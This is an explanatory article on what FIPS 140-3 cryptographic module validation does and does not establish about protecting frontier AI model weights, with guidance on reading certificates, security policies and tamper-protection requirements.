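# FIPS 140-3 certification and the protection of frontier AI model weights

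## What FIPS 140-3 certifies and what model weights are

Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3 is the standard the United States and Canada use to certify cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data and protects the keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2019. US federal agencies must use modules that meet it, and private companies may choose to. A developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, might therefore state that FIPS 140-3 certified cryptography protects its model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do.

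That statement can be true of the keys without establishing that the weights are protected. If the developer keeps the weights on disk as an encrypted file and the key in a certified module, a thief who copies the file can't use it without the key, and an independent laboratory has tested how the module guards that key. To run the model, though, the developer has to decrypt the file and load the weights into the memory of many graphics processors (GPUs), where they stay readable for as long as the model runs. The key may be as safe as before, but the weights are now outside the module, where the certificate does not cover them. An intruder with enough access to those machines could copy the weights without learning the key or defeating any certified component.

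### The module, its boundary and its secrets

Certification applies to cryptographic modules, not to companies, data centres or AI models. Under NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, a module can be hardware, software, firmware or any combination of them. For example, an encryption library on an ordinary server, a single chip or a dedicated device that stores keys can each be a module.

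ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the newest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, defines a module's cryptographic boundary as an "explicitly defined perimeter" around all of its components. Data enter and leave through defined interfaces. If a module decrypts a file and passes the result to another machine, its task ends when the readable data cross the output interface.

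Inside the boundary, most of the rules concern sensitive security parameters, which are of two kinds. A critical security parameter (CSP) is a secret, such as a cryptographic key, password or PIN, whose disclosure or alteration can compromise the module. A public security parameter, such as a public key, need not be secret, but an attacker must not be able to change or replace it. If an attacker replaced the public key that a module uses to check software updates with their own, the module would accept the attacker's updates.

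A certified module must also use approved security functions, which are the algorithms, key-management techniques and authentication techniques that NIST has accepted for protecting sensitive government information. One example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the usual cipher for stored files. A separate programme tests implementations of the algorithms by comparing their output with known answers. An implementation can pass this test without being part of a certified module, so "uses FIPS-approved encryption" is a weaker claim than "uses a FIPS 140-3 validated module".

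### Eleven areas and four Levels

The requirements fall into eleven areas. Five cover the module's specification; its interfaces; its roles, services and authentication; its software and firmware security; and its operating environment. Physical security covers attacks on the casing and circuits, while non-invasive security covers attacks that leave the module intact and infer its secrets, for instance from its power consumption. The remaining areas are the management of sensitive security parameters, self-tests, life-cycle assurance (from design to disposal) and the mitigation of other attacks. All eleven concern the module, and none covers the data it has decrypted once that data is in the computer that requested it.

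Within these areas, NIST grades modules from Level 1 to Level 4. *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), by the security-testing company atsec, lists many of the differences.

- Level 1 requires approved cryptography and a check that nobody has altered the module's software, and it lets the operator erase unprotected secrets by following a written procedure.
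- At Level 2 the module itself must enforce the rules for authenticating its operators, who have to replace any default password after first use, and the hardware must show signs of tampering.
- Level 3 adds a trusted channel, meaning a protected path by which secrets enter and leave, along with self-tests that run automatically and stronger physical protection.
- A Level 4 module must demand more than one proof of an operator's identity, withstand attempts to force it into error, and return to its factory state when it erases its secrets.

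The cryptographic techniques are identical at all four Levels, according to the introduction to the ISO/IEC standard, so a file encrypted with AES by a Level 1 software library is no easier to decipher than one encrypted by a Level 4 device with the same algorithm and key length. The Levels differ mainly in how hard it is to obtain the key. The test counts support this. According to atsec, a laboratory must produce 366 items of test evidence at Level 1 and 501 at Level 4, and physical security alone accounts for 63 of the 135 additional items.

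### Who draws the boundary, who tests and who validates

The vendor, the company that makes the module, decides where the boundary runs. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), a NIST publication on testing, gives the rules for documenting it. For a hardware module, the vendor must identify the software or firmware that each processor runs, the memory that holds its code and data, and the hardware it connects to. The vendor also supplies a block diagram that marks the boundary and labels every connection with the type of information it carries. The documentation can also include equipment outside the module that sends data to it or receives data from it.

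An accredited laboratory then examines the module. It works through a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true for the module to meet a requirement at a given Level. Each assertion comes with the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. Schaffer requires the laboratory to describe its method and report what it found, rather than just answer yes or no. The tester confirms that the diagram shows the module's boundary and that the documentation accounts for the components. The tester does not assess whether the boundary encloses what a particular customer most wants to protect, so the customer has to check that.

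The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together. The two agencies announced the programme in July 1995. Before then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office had to assess encryption products for itself, without standard requirements. CMVP reviewers read the report, send back comments and, once satisfied, issue the validation and add the module to a public database. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2025) describe the programme as one that "validates third-party assertions", which is fair, since the laboratory does the testing and the government reviews the evidence. In everyday use, "certification" and "validation" both mean the outcome of this process.

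According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, updated in April 2026, more than 1,000 validated modules are active. A FIPS 140-3 module stays on the active list for five years, or two if it received an interim validation. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, could be used for new systems only until 21 September 2026. NIST scheduled them to move to a historical list after that date, and agencies may keep using modules on that list only in existing systems. A developer who now cites "FIPS 140 certification" without the version may be relying on one of these older certificates.

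### The documents behind the certificate

FIPS 140-3 itself contains little about what a module must do. Its technical body is three pages long and consists mostly of references. FIPS 140-2 contained its own requirements, but for FIPS 140-3 NIST adopted two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790:2012, with corrections from 2015, contains the security requirements, and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 contains the tests. ISO and IEC sell both standards, while FIPS 140-3 is free.

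NIST modifies these texts through the special publications SP 800-140 and SP 800-140A to 140F. The first changes the evidence that vendors and testers must produce, and the six lettered volumes correspond to the six annexes of ISO/IEC 19790:2012. SP 800-140B, for example, governs the security policy, the public document that describes each validated module, its boundary and its rules of use. SP 800-140C replaces the international list of approved functions with NIST's own. At the level below this series, the CMVP interprets the requirements in its Implementation Guidance, often for one particular technology. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes how these documents relate to each other.

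FIPS 140-3 testing still uses the 2012 and 2017 editions of the two international texts, although ISO and IEC replaced both in February 2025. Schaffer specifies the older editions, but a clause in FIPS 140-3 says that "the latest edition of the referenced document" applies. Read alone, that clause would have brought the 2025 texts into force at once. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, updated in April 2026, still refers to the older editions. NIST's running log of changes to the guidance, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, has entries up to 20 November 2026, and none of them announces testing against the new editions.

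There is also a practical reason for the delay, since parts of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 will need guidance from the CMVP. *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (atsec, 2025) describes a talk on those parts by Carolyn French, the edition's lead editor. The additions she discussed include device attestation, in which hardware signs a report of what it is and what software it runs. NIST may move to the 2025 edition later, but on this evidence the programme has not begun to test against it, and a certificate issued in 2026 rests on the 2012 requirements.

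### Scope, and the warning about sufficiency

FIPS 140-3 applies to sensitive but unclassified information. US federal agencies must follow it whenever they need cryptography to protect such information, including on systems that contractors operate for them, though they may use modules approved for classified work instead. According to NIST's management manual, the government regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends validated modules to Canadian departments, and private organisations may choose whether to adopt the standard.

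Developers of AI models are not normally required to use validated modules to protect their own weights. If a developer runs a model for a federal agency, the requirement covers the agency's information, such as the documents its staff submit to the model. A company that has FIPS 140-3 modules may therefore have acquired them for that purpose and never used them to encrypt its weights.

NIST warns in FIPS 140-3 that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The operator must make sure that the module provides enough security for the owner of the information, and that someone has acknowledged and accepted the remaining risk. ISO/IEC repeat the warning and expect owners to assess their own risks and to use modules alongside access control, physical protection and prompt fixes for software flaws.

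The warning means that a validated module may contain a flaw the tests did not reveal, or may be the wrong protection for the asset even if it has no flaws. NIST says the primary goal of a security system is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. The requirements at a given Level are the same whether the module guards a payroll database or the weights of a frontier model, even though the payoff to a thief differs.

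### Weights, GPUs and the three states of data

A neural network, the kind of program behind current frontier models, consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers *x* and computes *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a large table of numbers, *b* is another list and *f* is a fixed function. The next layer takes *y* as its input. The model's weights are the numbers in all the tables *W* and lists *b*. The rest of the program can be quite short, and a capable model differs from a useless one of the same design in the values of its weights.

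Those values come from training. The developer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computation and data, but the product is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. A thief with the files, enough hardware and knowledge of the network's design can run the model without repeating the training or following any limits the developer placed on its use. Using a trained model to answer a request is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed while the user's text, converted into numbers, passes through the layers. A language model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment requires another pass.

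Training and inference both run on GPUs, processors that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. A GPU's arithmetic units read the weights from GPU memory, the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor die. GPUs read the same weights repeatedly during inference, and during training they also write new values back. A frontier model is too large for one GPU's memory, so the developer splits each copy across several GPUs and runs many copies to serve many users.

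Security engineers distinguish three states of data, and model weights pass through all of them. Weights are at rest when stored on a disk or in a backup, in transit when moving across a network, such as from a storage system to the servers that will run the model, and in use when a processor is computing with them. Encryption works well for the first two states because nobody needs to read the weights while they are stored or moving. A module encrypts them beforehand and a module decrypts them afterward, so an eavesdropper or disk thief sees only ciphertext.

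Data in use cannot stay encrypted with AES, because the GPU must compute with the true values. If it multiplied the encrypted table *W* by *x*, the result would be noise. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate directly with encrypted numbers, but it takes too much computation for ordinary training and inference at this scale. The usual alternative is confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates readable data from the machine's operator and from other software. The processor's design provides this protection, and a FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to it only to the extent that the relevant parts lie inside a validated boundary.

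Model weights also fall outside the definition of a CSP, which covers information, such as a key, whose disclosure compromises the module. If a model's weights leak, the module's keys remain secret, its self-tests still pass, and its certificate stays valid. The module that encrypts the weights handles them as ordinary data, which it takes in and gives out on request. The rules on storing, transferring and erasing secrets therefore apply to the key that encrypts the weights but not to the readable copy of the weights in GPU memory.

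## How to read a validation certificate and find its boundary

A developer that claims FIPS 140-3 protection for its weights should be able to give a certificate number. With that number, anyone can look up NIST's certificate page, which identifies the module and the validated versions, and the vendor's security policy, which describes the module's boundary and the secrets inside it. The certificate page takes a few minutes to read. The policy can be more than seventy pages long, but most of it concerns algorithms and self-tests, and a reader needs only a handful of entries to check the developer's claim.

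### The steps in order

1. Get the certificate number. A product name is not enough, because one product can have several certificates.
2. Look the number up in NIST's database and check that the status is active. The page also gives a sunset date, when the module is due to leave the active list. A revoked certificate supports no claim at all.
3. Compare the hardware and firmware versions on the page with those on the deployed device. The validation applies to those versions only, so a routine update can take a device outside it.
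4. Read the overall Level, then the Level in each area. The certificate page shows only the exceptions, and the full table is near the start of the security policy.
5. Read the caveats, which are conditions on the validation. One might require the operator to install and configure the module in a particular way.
6. Open the security policy and find the description and picture of the boundary. Check whether the asset the developer wants to protect is inside it.
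7. Look for excluded components. These are parts inside the boundary that the vendor has exempted from the requirements after showing that they cannot affect the module's security.
8. Find the approved mode, the configuration in which the module offers only approved services, and the way an operator confirms that it is on. Some modules also have a non-approved mode, and the validation does not cover their use in it.
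9. Read the table of sensitive security parameters. It gives each secret's purpose, where the module stores it, how it enters and leaves, and how the operator can erase it.

### Types of module and physical forms

The boundary depends on the type of module. A hardware module has a physical edge, such as a metal case or a block of resin, and the firmware running inside it is part of the module. A software module consists only of program code, so its boundary excludes the computer and the operating system. A firmware module is also code, but it runs on a device whose programs the user cannot freely change. A hybrid module combines software or firmware with separate hardware, such as an encryption library and the circuit that speeds it up, and its boundary includes both.

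This difference matters when a developer encrypts weights with a software library on its own servers. An administrator with full control of a server may be able to read the library's keys from memory, which would not contradict a Level 1 certificate. For software, the third step also includes the operating system and processor. The certificate lists the combinations the laboratory tested. The security policy may add "vendor-affirmed" combinations, on which only the vendor asserts that the module works the same way.

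Hardware modules come in three physical forms, which the certificate page lists under "embodiment". A single-chip module is one integrated circuit. An embedded multi-chip module, such as an expansion card in a server, is a set of connected chips built into a larger product, which may not be physically protected. A standalone multi-chip module, such as an encrypting router, has its own protective enclosure. A buyer can easily mistake the larger product for the embedded module inside it, because the buyer receives the whole product.

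A boundary can also run inside a chip. A sub-chip module includes one security block on a processor, which may generate keys, encrypt data and check signatures, but excludes the rest of the processor, including the circuits that do its main work. NIST's November 2026 lists of modules awaiting validation include a "Crypto Sub-Chip" from KIOXIA and a "Controller Sub Chip Security Subsystem" from Micron, both makers of memory chips. If a GPU maker drew its boundary this way, it could truthfully say that the GPU contains a validated module, even though the arithmetic units and the GPU memory holding the weights were outside the module.

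### One product, several Levels

The laboratory rates each area separately, and the overall Level is the lowest of the ratings. A module can therefore have stronger physical protection than its overall Level suggests. Apple's Secure Key Store, a hardware module that protects keys in Apple's processors, appears to be an example. On NIST's (2026) list of modules under review, the version for Apple's OS 26 has the label "SL2/PHY3". The list does not explain the label, but it probably means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. Apple's software modules on the same list have the label "SL1".

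Apple uses "SL" as an abbreviation for a FIPS security level. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the same letters for an unrelated scale, SL1 to SL5, which grades how well a developer protects its model weights against increasingly capable attackers. When Apple labels a module SL2, it means FIPS security level 2, not a rating on RAND's scale.

If the natural reading is right, a vendor could accurately advertise "Level 3 physical security" for such a module once NIST had validated it. But the module would only have to meet the Level 2 requirements in at least one other area, perhaps how it authenticates operators or how secrets enter and leave. A buyer who needs Level 3 throughout has to read the whole table.

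Some areas have no rating because the requirements do not apply. For example, a software module has no physical security rating because the computer it runs on is outside the boundary. If an area has no rating, the certificate provides no evidence about it, whatever the overall Level.

### A worked example: Entrust's nShield 5s

Entrust's nShield 5s is a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores and uses keys without releasing them in readable form. Suppose a developer keeps the key that protects its weights in an nShield 5s and describes the device as certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3. At least three certificates have been issued under that product name.

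| Certificate | First validated | Main firmware | Circuit boards | Sunset date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4745 | 31 July 2024 | 13.2.4 | PCA10005-01, revisions 03 and 04; PCA10051-01, revision 01 | 30 July 2029 |
| 4765 | 19 August 2024 | 13.4.5 | PCA10005-01, revisions 03 and 04 | 18 August 2029 |
| 5329 | 15 June 2026 | 13.4.5 | PCA10005-01, revisions 03 and 04 | 18 August 2029 |

A device running firmware 13.2.4 needs certificate 4745. Sec-certs, a website that compiles public certification records, lists that certificate as active. If the operator updates the firmware to 13.4.5, the device needs one of the other two certificates. A PCA10051-01 board running 13.4.5 matches none of the three.

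The two certificates for firmware 13.4.5 differ in their caveats. NIST's *Certificate #4765* includes the words "Interim validation", which are absent from the record of certificate 5329 in sec-certs' *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module*. The newer certificate is probably the full validation that followed the interim one. It kept the old sunset date, so it started with just over three years left instead of the usual five. The interim certificate had a five-year term, although interim certificates generally get two. A reader should therefore take the sunset date from the record instead of calculating it.

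#### What is inside and what is outside

Certificate 5329 is active, and its entries match the security policy. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) describes an embedded multi-chip module, a card that plugs into a server's PCIe slot, the standard connector for expansion cards. Hard, opaque epoxy resin covers the components. The boundary follows the heat sink and the outer edge of the resin on both sides of the circuit board, and there are no excluded components.

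The boundary contains the processor, the memory that holds firmware and keys, and the physical source of random numbers. The server is outside it, as are the programs that send the card requests to use its keys and the smartcards that operators use to prove their identity. Entrust also sells the card inside two network appliances, the nShield 5c and the nShield HSMi. The certificate covers the card in those products but not the appliance around it.

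The module is rated Level 3 in every area that has a rating. Entrust marks the operating environment, non-invasive security and the mitigation of other attacks as not applicable. The Level 3 rating therefore provides no evidence on whether the card resists an attacker who tries to infer keys from its power consumption. Programs reach the card through its connection to the server, which uses SSH, a common protocol for encrypted connections. Entrust states that the programme tested only the protocol's approved algorithms and key derivation.

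#### Which secrets the policy lists

The policy lists 43 sensitive security parameters. Thirty-one are critical security parameters, such as private keys and the internal state of the random number generators. The other 12 are public, mostly keys for checking signatures or another party's identity.

The developer's key falls under a single entry, "KA", which stands for any key that a customer's application uses. While the key is in use, it sits unencrypted in the card's working memory. It can leave only as a "key blob", a package encrypted with keys that the card derives from another secret, the logical token. The card can split this token into encrypted shares and write them to smartcards. Someone who steals a key blob from the server's disk can't read the key without the token.

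Several other secrets sit unencrypted in the card's permanent memory, including the module key and the key from which the card derives its internal SSH encryption keys. That memory is under the resin, so the protection of these secrets against someone holding the card depends on the card's physical defences.

None of the 43 entries corresponds to a customer's files. The card has a service for encrypting and decrypting data in bulk, which a developer could in principle use for its weights. But the card would then return the readable weights to the server, which is outside the boundary.

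#### What the operator must do

The caveat on certificate 5329 makes the validation conditional on installing, initialising and configuring the module as Section 11.3 of the policy specifies. In the current policy, Section 11.3 contains only the instruction that users must verify that the module is in its approved mode. The installation steps are in Section 11.1, so an operator needs to follow the whole chapter.

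The operator first inspects the card for signs of tampering on delivery, and Entrust recommends repeating the inspection every month. The operator then reads the firmware versions with one command-line tool and the product name and board revision with another, and compares them with the values in the policy. Next, the security officer creates a "Security World", Entrust's name for the set of keys and rules under which the card works, and selects the FIPS Level 3 mode. A status command should now list three active modes, including one called "FIPSLevel3Enforcedv2". In this configuration, the card offers only approved services and blocks the import or export of secret keys in readable form. The operator has to erase the card's unprotected secrets before leaving this configuration.

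An assessor can ask the developer for the output of these commands. This output is better evidence than an invoice or a product brochure because it identifies the device's firmware and current mode.

Entrust's policy is inconsistent about the version of the bootloader, the small program that starts the firmware. Its table of validated versions includes 14.2.2, but its list of values for the operator to check has 14.2.0 instead. An earlier edition of the policy, also from 2026, included neither in its table of validated versions. The discrepancy may be a typing error, but an assessor who finds either version on a device should ask Entrust which one the laboratory tested and use the latest edition of the policy.

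### Validated, compliant and in process

Only a module that has a certificate is validated. Vendors use several similar phrases that mean less.

"FIPS compliant" often means only that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements, perhaps because it uses approved algorithms. NIST stated as early as 2008 that approved algorithms alone were not enough. The word also has a legitimate use, because certificates under the old standard let a product containing a validated module carry a label saying it complied, provided it used the validated version throughout its life. NIST said the label implied no warranty or endorsement. When a developer says "compliant", it is useful to ask which module the claim refers to and what that module's certificate number is.

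"Uses a validated module" is a more precise claim, and it can be checked. It means that some component of the product has a certificate. The product may do much of its work outside that component and may be able to encrypt data with other code. The developer would have to show that the validated module encrypts the model weights, or at least protects the key.

A module described as "in process" has no certificate yet. The phrase can refer to either of two public lists, which represent very different amounts of progress. For a module to join the implementation-under-test list, an accredited laboratory must have a contract with the vendor and hold the module and its documentation. NIST (2026) calls the list "a marketing service for vendors" and says the CMVP has no detailed information about the modules on it. The government has reviewed nothing at this stage. The list had 226 entries on 28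 November 2026, and two of those displayed dated from 8 March 2024, so a module can stay there for more than two and a half years.

A module moves to the modules-in-process list when the laboratory submits its report, but being listed doesn't guarantee a certificate. The laboratory pays a fee, and the report waits for a reviewer. The CMVP, the laboratory and the vendor then work through the comments until the validation reaches its final stage. NIST had 183 modules on this list on 20 November 2026. Each displayed entry shows the current stage and the date it began, so an assessor can see whether a submission is moving.

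The nShield 5s is also on this second list, with a submission under review since 30 July 2026. The list doesn't include version numbers. The same product name can refer to a validated module or to one in process, so a developer can tell which claim they are entitled to make only by checking the versions on the device.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

NIST planned the 21 September 2026 deadline for FIPS 140-2 certificates years in advance, and vendors could not postpone it by updating their products. According to NIST, from April 2022 the CMVP accepted reports on FIPS 140-2 modules only if they did not change the certificate's sunset date.

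The published accounts of the move to the historical list were written before the deadline, so they show what was planned but can't confirm any certificate's current status. An assessor should check that status in NIST's database, where a certificate that moved on schedule would now be listed as historical, even if it is still listed as active in the developer's own documents.

A module with historical status keeps running, as Allison notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, an article from the Linux company CIQ, and the status does not weaken its encryption. Secure Controls Framework's *When do FIPS 140-2 validations expire and what happens after September 2026?* says that whether such modules remain acceptable in equipment already in use can depend on the agency or the contract. A private developer not bound by an agency's or a contract's rules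 can keep using the module, but should describe it as validated under FIPS 140-2, and as historical if the database lists it that way.

Some older devices will never have a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Entrust states in *nShield 5s certifications* that it will not submit the nShield Solo XC, an earlier HSM with a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 validation, for FIPS 140-3 testing. A developer that relies on a Solo XC would have to replace the hardware to claim FIPS 140-3 validation. Entrust says that a Security World created in FIPS mode on certain validated Solo XC firmware is compatible with the nShield 5s, so the developer would not have to create a new one.

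## What tamper evidence and tamper response require at each level

The physical security requirements of FIPS 140-3 cover attackers who have the module in hand and can pry it open, drill into it, heat it or interfere with its power supply. For example, a thief who takes an nShield 5s still has to get through its resin to reach the secrets underneath.

Tamper evidence means that a physical attack leaves visible signs, such as a torn seal. Tamper response means that the device acts automatically when it detects an attack, chiefly by erasing secrets. If a device has only tamper evidence, a thief may extract the key that protects a developer's weights, and the developer will not find out until the next inspection. Tamper response should erase the key before the thief reaches it.

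The ISO/IEC text is not freely available, so the table below draws on summaries by atsec (2019) and, for Level 4, on AMD's primer *Physical Security*.

| Level | Casing | Automatic erasure after a break-in | Extreme temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | Not required | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque, with tamper evidence | Not required | No requirement |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating | Required for removable covers and doors | Built-in protection or laboratory testing |
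| 4 | Protective envelope on all sides | Required for the whole enclosure | Built-in protection, plus protection against induced faults |

### Levels 1 and 2: ordinary parts and visible damage

A Level 1 hardware module must use production-grade components, meaning parts of normal commercial quality. It needs no seals, and its case may be easy to open. This can be reasonable if the building provides the protection. According to NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), the working group behind FIPS 140-1 (1994) considered a range of settings, including a guarded facility, an office and a completely unprotected location. NIST later abandoned that draft, so it shows the thinking behind the Levels but not the current rules. A developer could use the same reasoning to defend using a Level 1 module in a guarded data centre, but the argument is weaker when the threat is a technician who is allowed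 in.

Level 2, the level of Nvidia's H100 GPU, adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering that hides the circuits, so attackers can't easily work out where to drill. Juniper's *Applying Tamper-Evident Seals to the Cryptographic Module* describes a Level 2 device in a steel and aluminium case with no openings that expose its components. Juniper does not fit the seals at the factory, so the customer has to apply them. If the customer doesn't, the device could match its certificate in every version number and still lack tamper evidence.

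Seals are also of little use if an attacker can replace a broken one with an identical spare. According to atsec, each seal at Levels 3 and 4 must be uniquely identifiable, for example by a serial number. Security policies have an entry for the operator responsible for unused seals, and an assessor can ask who that is and where the spares are. From Level 2 upward, the vendor must document how the customer can detect tampering during delivery.

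### Level 3 does not always mean tamper response

According to atsec's 2019 table, Level 3 requires tamper detection and response only for modules with a removable cover or door. Such a module must detect when someone opens the cover or door and immediately erase its unprotected secrets. A module with neither can meet Level 3 by being hard to penetrate. Short summaries often leave out this distinction and say that Level 3 modules detect tampering and erase their keys.

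The security policies of two HSMs with Level 3 physical security differ on tamper response. The nShield 5s is a card covered in hard resin, with no door. The only erasure method in Entrust's policy is a factory reset, which an operator starts with a command. The card may have an automatic response that the policy omits, but its certificate is not evidence of one. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* describes an HSM in an aluminium housing that erases its most important keys when it detects an intrusion. The Level alone does not show whether a stolen device would erase its keys, so an assessor should read the policy's table of zeroization methods.

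A hard coating protects a module because anyone who grinds or pries it off is likely to ruin the circuits underneath. But if the module has no automatic response to tampering, an attacker can work slowly and practise on other copies of the same product.

The coating also has to stay hard at the lowest and highest temperatures at which the vendor intends the module to be used, stored or shipped, and Schaffer requires the laboratory to test it at both. These were 0°C and 95°C for the nShield 5s, and −10°C and 70°C for the QASM. The vendor chooses this range to suit normal handling, so the test doesn't show how the material behaves if an attacker chills or heats it well beyond those limits.

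Ventilation openings are a weak point in any enclosure. The concern at Level 2 is that someone could look through them and study the construction, and at Level 3 that someone could push a probe through and touch a circuit without leaving a trace. FIPS 140-2 listed two ways to prevent probing: a right-angle bend in the air passage or a solid obstruction behind the hole. Both restrict airflow, so a module that produces a lot of heat is harder to protect.

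Physical testing increases most between Levels 2 and 3. By atsec's count, the physical security area has 14 items of test evidence at Level 1, 27 at Level 2, 68 at Level 3 and 77 at Level 4. These totals cover every physical form, so no single module is subject to every item. The small increase at Level 4 is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a single item there can require the vendor to protect the module from every side.

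### What depends on the physical form

Every hardware module must use production-grade parts. Level 2 adds opacity and tamper evidence, and Level 3 adds environmental protection or testing. Other requirements depend on the module's physical form. FIPS 140-2, which is free to read, set these out separately for each form. Its wording no longer governs new validations, but it shows how the requirements differ by form.

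- A single-chip module has no cover to open. At Level 3, FIPS 140-2 required a hard, opaque coating or a strong enclosure. At Level 4, it required a coating so resistant to removal that prying it off or dissolving it would probably wreck the chip.
- An embedded multi-chip module could meet Level 3 with hard resin over the components or with a strong enclosure. Automatic erasure was compulsory only if the enclosure had a cover or door.
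- A standalone multi-chip module had the same choice, but it is more likely to have a case that opens for servicing, and therefore to need automatic erasure.

At Level 4, FIPS 140-2 required both multi-chip forms to have a tamper-detection envelope that could detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving. A switch under the lid would not be enough, because an attacker could leave the lid closed and drill through the base. FIPS 140-3 keeps the same principle. AMD describes its Level 4 as extending detection and response from the openings to the entire enclosure.

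### Temperature, voltage and induced faults

An attacker may be able to make a module malfunction without opening it. Electronics can make errors outside their normal temperature or voltage range, and an error at the right moment might expose a key. FIPS 140-3 addresses this in two ways.

With environmental failure protection (EFP), the module continuously measures its temperature and supply voltage. If either leaves the normal range, the module must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected secrets. With environmental failure testing (EFT), the laboratory exposes the module to extreme conditions, and the module passes if it keeps working normally, shuts down or erases its secrets. It may therefore not need sensors. At Level 3, the vendor can choose either method for each condition, while Level 4 requires EFP. The security policy has to state the method and the outcome.

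Both of the HSMs above use EFP. The nShield 5s shuts down if its temperature falls to 2°C or rises to 95°C, or if its voltage falls to 8 volts or rises to 14.5. The QASM shuts down at −10°C and 70°C, and it has two sets of voltage limits, one apparently for the processors that monitor for tampering.

Neither policy lists erasure as the result. A shutdown stops the module from computing under conditions that could cause errors, but it does not remove secrets from non-volatile memory, so the nShield's module key is still under the resin afterward.

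Fault injection is a more precise attack. The attacker uses a very brief voltage pulse, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse to make the processor skip an instruction or change a value. If the skipped instruction checks a password, the module may accept an incorrect password. A pulse can be too short or too local for ordinary temperature and voltage sensors to detect, so Level 4, unlike Level 3, requires specific protection against fault injection.

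### Side-channel attacks

Non-invasive attacks, often called side-channel attacks, can exploit a module's power consumption, radio emissions or timing. According to atsec, the defences against them need additional testing at Levels 3 and 4.

A module with a high overall Level may have had no such testing. Crypto4A, like Entrust, marks the area as not applicable in the policy of its Level 3 HSM. Testing depends on measurements and pass marks that NIST approves in SP 800-140F, and the most likely explanation for both entries is that the programme has had no approved ones to apply. A vendor may still have built in good defences, but a developer needs other evidence to rely on them, such as a laboratory report made under a different certification scheme.

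### The rules for zeroization

Every module must provide a way to erase its unprotected secrets. At Level 1, this can be a written procedure, but only if the operator is present or controls the process through a remote session. From Level 2, the module itself must erase the secrets, for instance by overwriting the memory with zeros or random data, and indicate when it has finished. Level 4 extends the requirement to protected secrets.

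Schaffer describes how a laboratory tests whether a module erases its secrets. The tester notes which secrets the module holds, gives the erase command and then tries to use each one. The tester also checks that erasure finishes before an attacker could obtain the secrets. The module must block all data output during erasure. The vendor must document why erased secrets cannot be recovered, and the tester must check that reasoning. For this part of the test, Schaffer does not require the laboratory to search the memory chips for traces of the secrets.

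Secrets may remain if the module has encrypted them with an approved algorithm or if they are inside another validated module. This exception makes fast erasure practical, because a module can encrypt thousands of stored keys with one root key and then make them all unreadable by erasing the root key.

An intrusion triggers automatic erasure in the QASM. The module's owner can also erase all user keys with a signed request. Anyone with physical access can erase them too, though not read them, by holding down two buttons for five seconds, one of them in a pinhole on the front. If the device holds the only copy of the key to a developer's weights, erasing that key causes an outage.

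According to atsec, vendors must document how to securely sanitise a Level 1 or 2 module at the end of its life, and how to destroy a Level 3 or 4 module. An assessor can ask whether the developer followed those instructions for the HSMs it has replaced.

### How a tamper-responding device works

Designs differ, but a typical device with a full envelope works as follows.

1. The manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a flexible sheet printed with thin conductive tracks, which run back and forth across the whole surface. It then sets the package in hard resin. A drill can't reach the circuits without breaking a track or pressing two together.
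2. A monitoring circuit passes a small current through this mesh. A broken track or a short circuit changes the electrical reading.
3. Other sensors measure temperature and voltage, and some devices also detect light or radiation.
4. A battery powers the mesh, the sensors and the key memory when the device is unplugged. Without it, a thief could disconnect the device first and open it afterwards.
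5. The most important key is in a small memory that needs constant power to keep its contents. When a sensor triggers the alarm, a circuit overwrites this memory or cuts its power, and the key disappears.
6. The remaining secrets are in permanent memory, encrypted under the key that has just disappeared. The device restarts without them or refuses to start.

Two properties of memory chips complicate the fifth step. Very cold memory can keep its contents for a while after losing power, so a device has to react to cold before an attacker can exploit this. A value that stays in the same memory cells for years can also leave a faint physical imprint, which designers can counter by regularly changing how or where the device stores the value.

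Crypto4A's policy explains the erasure unusually clearly, though it doesn't describe a mesh or a battery. The QASM has two anti-tamper processors, each with a 256-bit tamper key in its working memory. Each processor is "constantly cycling" its key, probably to avoid leaving an imprint in the memory. The tamper keys decrypt parts of the module's other root keys. When the module detects an intrusion, it erases both tamper keys, along with the key that decrypts its firmware and a key that protects data for the surrounding appliance. It then sends an alert signal and restarts, which clears everything in working memory. Without the firmware key, the normal firmware can't start.

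#### IBM's secure coprocessors

IBM's secure coprocessors, cards that hold a small computer inside a tamper-detecting package, are the classic example of Level 4. In 1998 the IBM 4758 became the first device validated at Level 4, under FIPS 140-1. Its circuits sat inside a metal shield against electromagnetic emissions, surrounded by a sensing mesh, hard resin and an outer casing. Batteries kept the tamper detection running from the factory onward, and triggering it erased the secrets in battery-backed memory.

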